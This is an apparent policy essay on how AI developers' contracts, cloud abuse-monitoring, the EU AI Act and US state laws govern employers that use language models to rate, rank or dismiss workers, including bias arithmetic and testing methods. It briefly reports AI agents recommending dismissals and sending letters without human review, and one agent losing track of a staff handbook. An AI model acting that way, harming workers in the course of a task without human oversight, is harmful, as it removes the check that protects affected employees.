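Cloud companies keep some requests for a while so that automated tools can search them for abuse. The rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* differ by model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review anything its classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. These rules don't cover OpenAI's main open-weight models.

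AWS doesn't share the stored text with the developers. Under the earlier Bedrock terms, Anthropic learned how much a customer used the service and received alerts about harmful content, but didn't receive the content itself. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that AWS changed its terms in June so that AWS can notify Anthropic of metadata in requests. Metadata, such as the time a request arrived, would rarely reveal that a cashier lost a job.

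Thirty days is a short time in an employment dispute. If the software recommends the dismissal in March and the cashier learns of the recommendation from documents in a lawsuit that autumn, the cloud company will probably have deleted its copy. The vendor and the retailer may still have theirs, but their conduct is in question.

Storing requests for longer would help less than it seems, because the breach usually doesn't appear in them. Even if AWS kept every request forever, it would not know whether the manager read the recommendation, opened the time records or listened to the cashier.

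Agents are a partial exception. If an agent recommends a dismissal and sends the letter two seconds later, the log is good evidence that nobody reviewed the recommendation. A developer or cloud company could search for that pattern without judging whether the dismissal was fair. It would need to identify which tool sends dismissal letters and allow for cases where a person had already made the decision.

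### What a developer can do about a breach

A developer that suspects a breach can ask questions. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" about their use, and AWS's customers must give information about their intended uses and compliance. Neither company has the right to go on site to inspect the retailer's dismissal files. OpenAI's 2025 agreement provides only for audits of OpenAI itself, and its customers can ask for reports on its security.

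Anthropic's right to information also applies only to its customer, the vendor in the example. The vendor can't provide the retailer's records unless the retailer gives it access. To enforce the restrictions it passes down, the vendor would therefore need its own right to ask the retailer how it reviews dismissals, and perhaps to see a sample of its records with the names removed.

The developer's strongest power is to cut off access. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow its access before suspending or terminating it. It can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy, and it isn't liable for the customer's losses. OpenAI can ask a business customer to suspend one person's account, and can suspend the account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly.

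These powers fit a manager with a company ChatGPT account better than HR software, which may send every employer's requests through the vendor's single account. If Anthropic suspended that account because of one retailer, hundreds of other employers could lose the tool, including those that review every dismissal carefully. Anthropic might accept that disruption to stop an attack on a power grid, but it would probably hesitate over a missed review. It also earns money from the vendor. Anthropic would more likely warn the vendor and ask it to deal with the retailer.

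Developers sometimes give up part of their power to suspend customers. OpenAI's ordinary business agreement lets it suspend customers for breaking its policies, but the government version allows suspension only when the law requires it or in a "Security Emergency". That term includes a credible risk of harm, so it might cover some dismissals of workers. If OpenAI suspends an agency over a policy violation, the agency can challenge the suspension through the government's contract disputes process. The government doesn't indemnify OpenAI, and both sides must sign any material change to the policies.

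An addendum to the same government agreement, which covers a secure version of OpenAI's programming interface, requires a person to review AI-generated code before an agency uses it. The addendum has no similar requirement for personnel decisions, which fall under the general usage policies.

The public would have trouble judging how often developers act on breaches of their restrictions on employment uses. The commercial terms don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to disclose warnings or suspensions, and a vendor that received one would have good reason not to disclose it. A developer could fix this by publishing how many accounts it warned or suspended for employment uses, without naming them.

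A developer has no account to suspend when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, so Meta couldn't cut off OPM staff who ran Llama 2 locally. Meta can end the Llama 2 licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta can't delete it remotely. It would have to learn about the breach and go to court, and it may have little reason to do that for another organisation's employee. If the licence had no restrictions on use, using the model to manage workers wouldn't breach it.

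### Why developers still use contracts

Despite these gaps, contracts have advantages over the alternatives. Anthropic can change its employment rules with 30 days' notice, while a new law often takes years. The same rules apply to vendors in Texas, Germany and Singapore, including in places where the law gives workers little protection from automated decisions. A vendor whose whole product runs on one model has to take the threat of losing access to that model seriously, even if the developer rarely cuts off access.

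Contracts can also work without enforcement. Many companies follow rules because their lawyers read them and don't want trouble. A vendor's lawyer can cite Anthropic's text to win an argument with a product manager who wants to remove the review step. This effect would be strongest at large, cautious companies and weakest at small employers without lawyers and among managers acting alone.

A developer can weaken a rule as quickly as it can strengthen one. Anthropic loosened its rules on employees in 2025 and tightened them again in 2026, and the affected workers had no vote on either change.

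### Whether the worker can enforce the rule

The cashier has the most to lose from a missed review but isn't a party to any of these contracts. Someone outside a contract generally can't sue when one party breaks a promise to another. The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries, people whom the parties meant to benefit and whom the law allows to enforce the promise.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers and the 2026 government version both state that there are no intended third-party beneficiaries and that no outsider gains a right to sue. In its terms for individuals, however, OpenAI makes its suppliers and distributors beneficiaries of the section that limits liability, so they can rely on that protection even though they never signed.

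Anthropic's commercial terms don't mention third-party beneficiaries, so whether a third party can enforce them depends on general law, which for customers outside Europe is California law. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee tried to enforce her employer's contract with a payroll company, claiming she hadn't received all her wages. The California Supreme Court asked three things: whether the contract would benefit her, whether benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the parties, and whether letting her sue would fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. It ruled against her, mainly because the employer had hired the payroll company for the employer's own benefit.

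The cashier's case would be somewhat better than hers. Anthropic's usage policy describes the high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals", which is evidence that they were intended to benefit people like the cashier. But the vendor signed the contract to get a model, and the only beneficiaries named in the terms are the parties and those who take over from them. The terms also require disputes to go to private arbitration. A court would probably conclude that neither side expected lawsuits from the employees of the vendor's customers. If the cashier did win, the contract's limits would probably still apply, including a cap equal to what the vendor paid Anthropic over the previous year.

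Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It generally keeps the older rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a European cashier would have an even weaker claim. Employment and discrimination law may give workers other claims, but those don't depend on the developer's contract.

A worker can still complain to the developer. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs, and OpenAI has a form for reporting misuse. Neither company promises to investigate or to tell the worker what action it took. The worker also has to know which company to contact, but Anthropic's disclosure rule lets an employer say it uses AI without naming the model.

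A developer could give affected workers the right to enforce the review rule by making them beneficiaries of it, or could require vendors to do so in their contracts with employers. Developers are unlikely to do either voluntarily, because thousands of workers could then sue their customers. A union could more directly get the retailer to promise its staff, in a collective agreement, that a qualified person will review every dismissal. The cashier or the union could then enforce that promise without knowing which model, cloud company or vendor was involved.

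## Who is legally responsible when an employer changes the purpose

The law can impose duties on an employer even if it has never read the developer's terms. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for software that is used to manage people but wasn't designed for it. Under the Act, an employer that turns a harmless system into one that rates staff can take on the legal duties of a company that makes such systems. Most of those duties don't apply until December 2027. American laws mostly hold the employer responsible from the start, whatever the software was designed to do.

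### How the AI Act assigns responsibility

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system and has much lighter duties. The Act also distinguishes models from systems, and its employment rules apply to systems. The model behind Claude is a general-purpose model, while the Claude app and HR software built on the model are systems.

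How the EU AI Act regulates a system depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation. If that purpose is on the Act's Annex III list, the system is normally "high-risk", and the provider has to meet strict requirements before employers may use it. Employment is on the list because systems used for it can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, according to *Recital 57* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

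The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes amendments from July 2026, lists three ways a deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third way explicitly includes general-purpose systems. When a third party becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system.

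The original provider must still help the new one, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, though it can protect its trade secrets.

A developer that supplies only a model has a separate duty to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, access and other help the provider needs. Developers that forbid high-risk uses are not exempt, though they could refuse to sign. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the duty would work when an employer downloads an open-weight model, since the employer and the developer may never be in contact.

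### Which uses count as managing workers

Annex III covers recruitment and decisions on the terms of work, promotion and termination. It also covers monitoring or evaluating workers, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this list broadly. A system can "make decisions" even if a person formally decides, as long as that person relies significantly on its output. Systematic monitoring is covered even if nobody's pay or hours change. Minor daily arrangements, such as allocating office space or moving a lunch break, are not covered.

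Adding human review doesn't lower a system's legal risk classification. The Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change the system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Under the developers' usage policies, by contrast, human review is the main condition for allowing an employment use.

The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. But a system is never exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. Rating an employee is almost always profiling. A vendor can't avoid the rules by having one component summarise and another score, because the Commission would assess the two together.

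Under this interpretation, the Act would cover uses that Anthropic's special conditions might not. Three of the four cases invented earlier are fairly clear:

- The summary of a year's messages is covered if it evaluates the employee's behaviour, with or without a recommendation.
- A rota that gives the best shifts to the most reliable staff closely resembles a scheduler that the Commission lists as high-risk.
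- A ranking for layoffs evaluates performance and informs dismissals.

Anthropic's policy excludes fixed rules, such as the warehouse's rule of dismissing anyone who is late three times, but the Commission counts punctuality as behaviour and dismissal as termination. The Commission would exempt a system that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end. The warehouse's agent goes further and sends the dismissal letter. If the warehouse used a simple spreadsheet formula instead, the Act might not apply, because the formula probably isn't an AI system.

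### An assistant that starts rating staff

Suppose an insurer in the Netherlands builds an assistant on a general-purpose model to answer employees' questions about company policy. Over two years, the insurer finds more uses for the assistant.

| Step | What the assistant does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers questions about leave and expenses | Not high-risk |
| 2 | Counts questions by topic, without names, so HR can rewrite confusing policies | Not high-risk |
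| 3 | Tells managers which employees keep asking about rules they should know | High-risk, because it monitors individuals' behaviour |
| 4 | Scores each employee's knowledge of the rules for the annual review | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people |

The European Commission's *Employment*, a list of examples, includes an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policies. The assistant isn't a recruitment system, but it may become high-risk if it monitors workers or contributes to performance evaluations.

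The insurer built the assistant, so it was already the provider at step 1, although the system carried few duties then. If it had bought the assistant from a vendor, it would have started as a deployer, and Article 25 would probably make it the provider at step 3. Either way, it must meet the requirements before it starts using the new function.

By then, the insurer needs:

- a process for finding and reducing risks to staff, with tests of the system's accuracy and robustness
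- suitable data, technical documentation and automatic logs
- instructions for use and a design that lets people oversee the system
- a quality management system, which sets out who is responsible for all this
- a conformity assessment, which it can usually carry out itself for employment systems, followed by a signed declaration, a CE mark and an entry in an EU database.

The insurer is also the deployer, so it must assign competent people to oversee the system and must tell employees and their representatives before using it on them.

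An HR department that has just added a scoring prompt is unlikely to have any of this. It also can't describe the model's weaknesses without the developer's help. The insurer can follow a technical standard on quality management that came out in October 2026, but the other standards for high-risk systems are still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which it updated that month. Many employers would probably find it cheaper to drop the scores or buy a product from a vendor that has already done the work.

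### A manager with an ordinary chatbot

The law is much less clear when a manager pastes notes about an employee into a chatbot and asks for a rating. The Act's definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, excludes only personal, non-professional use. Writing an appraisal is professional use, so either the employer or the manager is the deployer. It is the employer if the manager uses a company account, but it could be the manager if they use a private account without the employer's knowledge, because the employer may not be using the chatbot "under its authority".

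Whether anyone has changed the chatbot's purpose depends on its original purpose. Some developers market a general-purpose system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission's draft would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

If the final guidelines keep this approach, the Claude and ChatGPT apps could be high-risk systems, with Anthropic and OpenAI as the providers, because both companies' usage policies attach conditions to employment uses but don't exclude them. The employer would be only a deployer, because it would be using the chatbot for one of its intended purposes.

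Developers can reasonably object that the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as something outside that purpose. The European Commission's guidelines blur this distinction by using foreseeability to widen the intended purpose. This approach could make nearly every popular chatbot high-risk, because people can also use one to mark exams or assess loan applicants. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

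If the developer has clearly excluded employment decisions, one could argue that the manager changes the chatbot's purpose by typing the request. The manager or the employer would then need to produce technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a single conversation, which nobody will do. One could also argue that the developer's documents define the purpose and a prompt can't change it. The request is then misuse, and the employee has no provider of a high-risk system to hold responsible.

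The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may resolve this. A sensible test would be how organised the use is. An employer that gives every manager a standard prompt, a rating scale and instructions to paste in the sales figures has more or less built a system for rating staff, while a manager who improvises on one evening has not.

### Whether a developer can avoid duties by excluding the use

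A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude a use from the intended purpose if the developer's other materials contradict it. If a developer forbids employment decisions in its terms but publishes a customer story about a company that halved the time it spends on appraisals, the Commission would still count appraisals as part of the intended purpose. It wants developers to describe any limits clearly and consistently in all their materials.

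A developer has fewer duties if it clearly and consistently excludes employment uses. Those uses probably won't make its chatbot count as high-risk, and the developer doesn't have to help an employer that ignores the exclusion.

This exemption is fair to a developer that really doesn't want its system used to manage people, because it would be odd to make the developer help a customer who is breaking its rules. But the exemption could reward a developer for banning a use that it knows is common and does little to stop. The employer would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the chatbot's documentation or known failure modes, which would put its employees at greater risk than if it could get this information.

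### When the EU rules begin

The AI Act's high-risk rules for employment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and guidance were ready, but the EU's lawmakers preferred fixed dates, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the changes came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

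An employer that starts rating staff with a chatbot in December 2026 therefore has none of the high-risk duties described above. The Act also largely exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives employers and vendors a reason to introduce rating tools before that date. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model behind a tool would count as a significant change.

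Some protections already apply. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source models, have also had to provide documentation to companies that build systems on those models. European data protection and discrimination laws apply regardless of the delay.

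### Rules in the United States

American states mostly regulate what an employer does with a tool, so they have less need for a rule for when an employer changes its purpose. Discrimination law still applies to an employer that uses ChatGPT to choose whom to fire, even though ChatGPT is a general writing assistant.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on employers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect | None |
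| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Notices and disclosures when automated tools materially influence decisions |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect; notice to employees |
| California's civil rights regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated tools; employers keep records for four years |
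| California SB 7 | Vetoed in October 2025 | None |
| California SB 947 | Signed in September 2026; probably takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No dismissal or discipline by AI alone |

Colorado's original AI act was the closest American equivalent to the EU's approach, because it also regulated "high-risk" systems. The governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026. The replacement law covers technology that materially influences important decisions. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to check the tools they use for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management.

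The new law is weaker in one important respect because it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). But it gives duties to developers as well as employers and divides liability for discrimination by fault, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start date.

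Illinois's law covers decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It doesn't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate, so a manager who trusts a biased chatbot in good faith can still cause the employer to break the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, because he considered its restrictions overly broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He signed the second, SB 947, a year later. Before the signing, the bill's sponsor described it as the first law of its kind in the country (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

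Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on reports by CNBC and the Guardian, describes the Act's requirements. If an employer relies "primarily" on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as peer reviews or the personnel file. The employer must also give the employee written notice that it primarily used AI, a description of the data involved, and the name of a person who can explain the decision.

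This is more specific than any of the developers' review rules. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary and finds it plausible has not corroborated anything. At Andon Market in San Francisco, the staff who approved the dismissal would have had to check Luna's recommendation against other evidence.

SB 947's weak point is the word "primarily", because an employer can claim that the model was one input among several, and an employee would need the manager's chat history to prove otherwise. The law also may not help someone who loses a raise because of a model's rating, since it concerns discipline and dismissal.

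### Whether the vendor can be liable

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a software vendor is liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

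Workday argued that it wasn't the employer and so wasn't covered by federal employment discrimination law. In July 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated to it the traditional hiring task of rejecting or advancing applicants. The judge distinguished Workday's software, as alleged, from a tool that applies an employer's criteria by rote. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

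The case widened to state law in 2026. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, but the judge called this "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She noted that the argument would expose the California company to the laws of every other state. In June she refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

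These rulings let the case continue but don't establish that Workday's tools discriminated. They do show that a vendor can't assume its customers will bear all the liability. The agency argument would be much harder to extend to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI when it supplies only the model. An employer that buys screening software hands part of its hiring process to the vendor, but it may not know which model the vendor uses. The developer would be most exposed to liability if it sold a screening product itself.

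### Who should have the duties

The main argument for putting the duties on the employer is that the employer decides how the model is used. It decides whether a score leads to a training course or a dismissal, holds the personnel records, and can stop using the model at any time. If developers were liable for every employer's decision, they might block all HR work, including harmless tasks such as explaining the parental leave policy.

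The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it has the training records and can run thousands of tests, while a restaurant with twelve employees can't realistically assess a language model. It is also wasteful for ten thousand employers to look for the same flaw separately. And the developer can change the model after an employer has tested it. CERRE similarly stresses that AI systems change frequently, which makes it harder to tie responsibility to a single moment.

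Each argument is right about a different risk. In the hiring experiments, a model could seem fair with a plain prompt and become biased once an employer's details were added, so a developer's tests can't replace the employer's. But an employer that finds a strange pattern in its ratings may be unable to tell whether its prompt or the model caused it. The best division would make employers responsible for testing and justifying their own use of the model, and developers responsible for disclosing what they know and helping with those tests.

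Article 25 comes close to this, but it exempts developers that exclude high-risk uses, which is a serious gap. Lawmakers could require those developers to disclose known failure modes anyway. This would take little extra work, because the developers have already found the failures, and they wouldn't have to support a use they forbid. Small employers would still struggle to run their own tests, so it makes sense to place more of the duty on vendors, who can test a product once for many customers and know that it will be used to manage people.

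## Whether a developer's evaluation can anticipate an employer's use

A developer does most of its testing before any employer has written a prompt, chosen a rating scale or set a cutoff. More testing by the developer won't do much to prevent harm to workers if that harm comes mainly from those choices. But if it comes mainly from weaknesses in the model that show up in almost any workplace, the developer could find them once for all employers.

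### Whether safety belongs to the model

In the March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. Their examples are mostly about misuse. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link, may look like an ordinary email about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

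A manager's request can be just as uninformative. A manager might write "Summarise this year's messages" when preparing either a thank-you speech or a dismissal.

The argument applies to employers only if harm to workers depends on the whole configured system rather than the model alone, employers' choices are too numerous to test, and the developer cannot see those choices.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't go that far. They thought their argument applied "less strongly" to bias and accidents than to misuse, and they accepted that studying a model makes sense when people rely on its flawed legal or medical advice. A manager who trusts a model's low rating of an employee is more like a patient who trusts bad medical advice than like a criminal who wants a phishing email. The essay therefore gives less support to scepticism about employment tests than its title suggests.

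*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness depends on how people deploy a model, so nobody can guarantee it by fixing the model alone. Even removing a bias can cause problems. A model trained never to produce racist language may be useless for finding old property deeds that barred buyers of certain races, and an HR department investigating a racist remark could have the same problem.

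In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe responded to Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that ruling out either kind is unhelpful. On this view, someone has to check whether each weakness appears wherever people use the model or only in some setups.

### How a cutoff changes the outcome

An employer can change which applicants pass just by moving the cutoff score. Suppose a model scores job applicants from two groups. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. This gap is small enough that the two curves overlap by about 92%.

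If the employer interviews everyone who scores above the first group's average, half of the first group and about 42% of the second group pass, so the second group's pass rate is 0.84 times the first group's. If the employer raises the cutoff so that only 10% of the first group pass, about 6.9% of the second group pass, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

In general, let *c* be the cutoff, measured in standard deviations above the first group's average, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then

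ratio of pass rates = (1 − Φ(*c* + 0.2)) / (1 − Φ(*c*))

| Share of first group that passes | Share of second group that passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 36% | 28.8% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 19.1% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

American employers often compare such ratios with 0.8. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the main federal agency for employment discrimination. Under the Guidelines, if the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group.

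In this example, the ratio crosses 0.8 when the employer passes about 36% of the first group. An employer that interviews half of that group would usually avoid suspicion, while one that interviews a tenth would not, even if both used the same model and prompt on the same applicants. Even a developer that had measured the gap perfectly couldn't have known whether an employer's ratio would be above or below 0.8.

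The ratio alone doesn't show that the model is biased, because one group may have less of a skill the job requires. Under the Guidelines, an employer can justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance.

The rule is also only a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, while a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer has 50 applicants from each group and passes five from the first, passing three from the second instead of four lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. The employer would need about 1,300 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 10% and 6.9% at the usual level of statistical significance, and few employers have that many for one job.

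The rule can hide a large difference when it is applied to layoffs. If a company keeps 90% of one group and 86% of another, the ratio of the two retention rates is 0.96, which easily passes, even though the company dismisses 10% of the first group and 14% of the second.

The Guidelines may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the government's HR agency, has removed references to them from its hiring rules. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates are only targets.

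Title VII still allows claims over practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, and private plaintiffs can bring them whatever the EEOC does. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends this part of the law because it judges any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires. A case on the same kind of liability is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, but the ruling will not change the arithmetic of cutoffs.

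A developer or vendor could use this arithmetic to help employers. By comparing average scores, a tester can detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations with only about 400 applicants per group, and the applicants can be fictitious. A vendor could then publish the gap with a table like the one above, and each employer could look up its own cutoff. But this works only if the gap stays the same in the employer's setup. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a company's details to a prompt created a gap that hadn't appeared with a plain prompt.

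### Whether there are too many setups to test

Employers can set up a model in more ways than anyone could test one by one. Suppose they make only six choices: the answer format, the type of job, the company description, the kind of record, the strictness of the instructions and how much the model reasons before answering. With five options for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible setups.

A developer doesn't have to test every possible setup. Software engineers face a similar problem and often choose tests that cover every pair of settings, since many faults depend on only one or two settings. For six choices with five options each, 25 well-chosen setups include every possible pair of options, and 125 include every possible set of three. Each setup would need many test files, but a developer can run thousands of automated tests.

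Testing combinations of three settings would be worth the extra work, because the bias in Karvonen and Marks's study depended on how company details, reasoning and a strict acceptance rate combined. A developer that started from a plain prompt and changed one setting at a time could have missed this.

This method covers only the settings the tester thinks of. At Andon Market, for instance, the agent lost track of the staff handbook. A tester working from a list of prompts and rating scales would probably not have included that situation.

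The developer at least knows which tasks to test. Anthropic's usage policy lists them, so the company can write test cases for them. The polls of managers identify many of the same tasks. Developers can't reasonably claim to be surprised by this use, although neither source includes the prompts managers write.

Passing in all 125 setups wouldn't show that the model is safe in an employer's own setup. Failing in most of them would be much stronger evidence that it is unsafe there, because the employer would need a reason to think its setup was an exception. The order effect that Roy and colleagues found in all four of their models would be a good one to test this way.

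### What usage data reveal

Developers can also see some of what managers type. Anthropic's Economic Index, a continuing study of how people use Claude, sorts use by occupation and by whether people collaborate with the model or delegate to it. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave it and whether the task succeeded. The company could add questions about personnel decisions, such as whether the user wants an assessment of a particular employee, whether they request a number, and whether they mention pay or dismissal.

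The samples are large enough to build realistic tests from. The Decoder reports that the edition based on February 2026 data covered one million conversations. Even if only one in a thousand concerned an employee's performance, Anthropic would have about 1,000 examples to use, without anyone reading the originals.

The Index's headline findings, which cover topics such as coding, differences between countries and the times of day when people ask for the news, give little idea of how often managers ask Claude to rate or rank their staff. A count of these requests would also be hard to interpret, because a manager can rank forty people for layoffs in one conversation, so a tiny share of use could affect many jobs.

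Tests built from usage data will need regular updates. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months, according to The Decoder. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) says that early adopters concentrate on valuable uses like coding, while later adopters bring a much wider range of tasks. Managers who are new to chatbots may use them differently from the managers in last year's sample.

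The data also leave out some of the most relevant cases. The January transcripts came from the Claude app and Anthropic's API, so they wouldn't include an HR vendor that uses Claude through another company's cloud. And a transcript usually ends before the employer decides, so it can't show what happened to the employee.

In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and reported the first results of a survey it had launched in April. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Similar interviews could also establish who approves a model's ratings and what happens to people below the cutoff, but researchers would need to interview rejected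 applicants separately.

Raman and colleagues describe an internal bias audit in which OpenAI used its access to conversations to compare ChatGPT's responses to users from different backgrounds. Such an audit could show whether female managers get worse advice than male ones, but not whether ChatGPT rates female employees lower, because the employees aren't the users.

A developer could see more of how employers use its model by linking conversations to personnel files, but this would give an AI company access to the medical leave and disciplinary records of people who never agreed to it. Keeping some of this information from the developer protects workers, so vendors and employers have to provide the missing evidence.

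A developer can partly make up for the limits of single conversations by looking at the whole account. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to identify misuse afterwards from hundreds of queries than to judge each request as it arrives. If one account requests forty appraisals in a week, someone is probably running a review round. The developer could then show the user its employment rules, which would be more useful than refusing the next request.

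### Simulated workplaces and field trials

Simulations let a developer study a model's decisions about workers without putting anyone's job at risk. A developer could pay HR professionals to invent a company with 200 employees, including their emails, sales figures and leave records, and to agree beforehand on which employees had done well. It could then simulate a year of performance reviews with different models, managers and company rules. Unlike a multiple-choice question, this could reveal whether an agent forgets a policy after three months or lets a manager's early remark influence its later reviews.

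An invented company will still be tidier than a real one. Raman and colleagues distinguish tests based on real data from those that use synthetic text or controlled changes to it. Controlled changes help isolate a cause, such as a name, but they can mislead if researchers ignore how people talk about identity. Raman and colleagues cite a benchmark example involving "Norwegian salmon" that conflated nationality with race. They therefore recommend using realistic data for the main assessment and controlled changes for diagnosis.

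A supervised field trial would come closer to the employer's actual use. With employees' knowledge, an employer and its vendor could run one over two review rounds:

1. Managers complete the first round as usual, and their ratings become final before anyone sees the model's.
2. The model rates the same employees from the same records, but nobody acts on its ratings.
3. Independent assessors examine a sample of the files, including some on which the manager and the model agreed.
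4. In the second round, the employer shows the model's ratings to a randomly chosen half of the managers. Someone outside their departments checks the results before they affect pay.

Steps 1 to 3 would test the model's judgment, and step 4 would measure how much it influences managers. The comparison with managers working alone also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it.

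The main difficulty is that a newer model may be released during an employer's trial. This could easily have happened with Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 followed within a few months. The employer could keep the old version for a while if the vendor allowed it, or repeat only the quicker tests on the new one. A trial at one insurer would also be weak evidence about the model's use in a hospital.

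Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer has good reason to look for flaws it can fix, but less reason to document harmful uses it can't prevent, since it would then have to admit that it released the model knowing about them. They recommend that outsiders lead tests for such uses. In employment, a developer could face this problem if it found that its model rated workers unfairly in common HR setups and had no fix. Internal teams can still use data and model details that outsiders rarely get. Raman and colleagues conclude that both kinds of testing are necessary, and that outside auditors need better access and legal protection.

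### Testing the whole system

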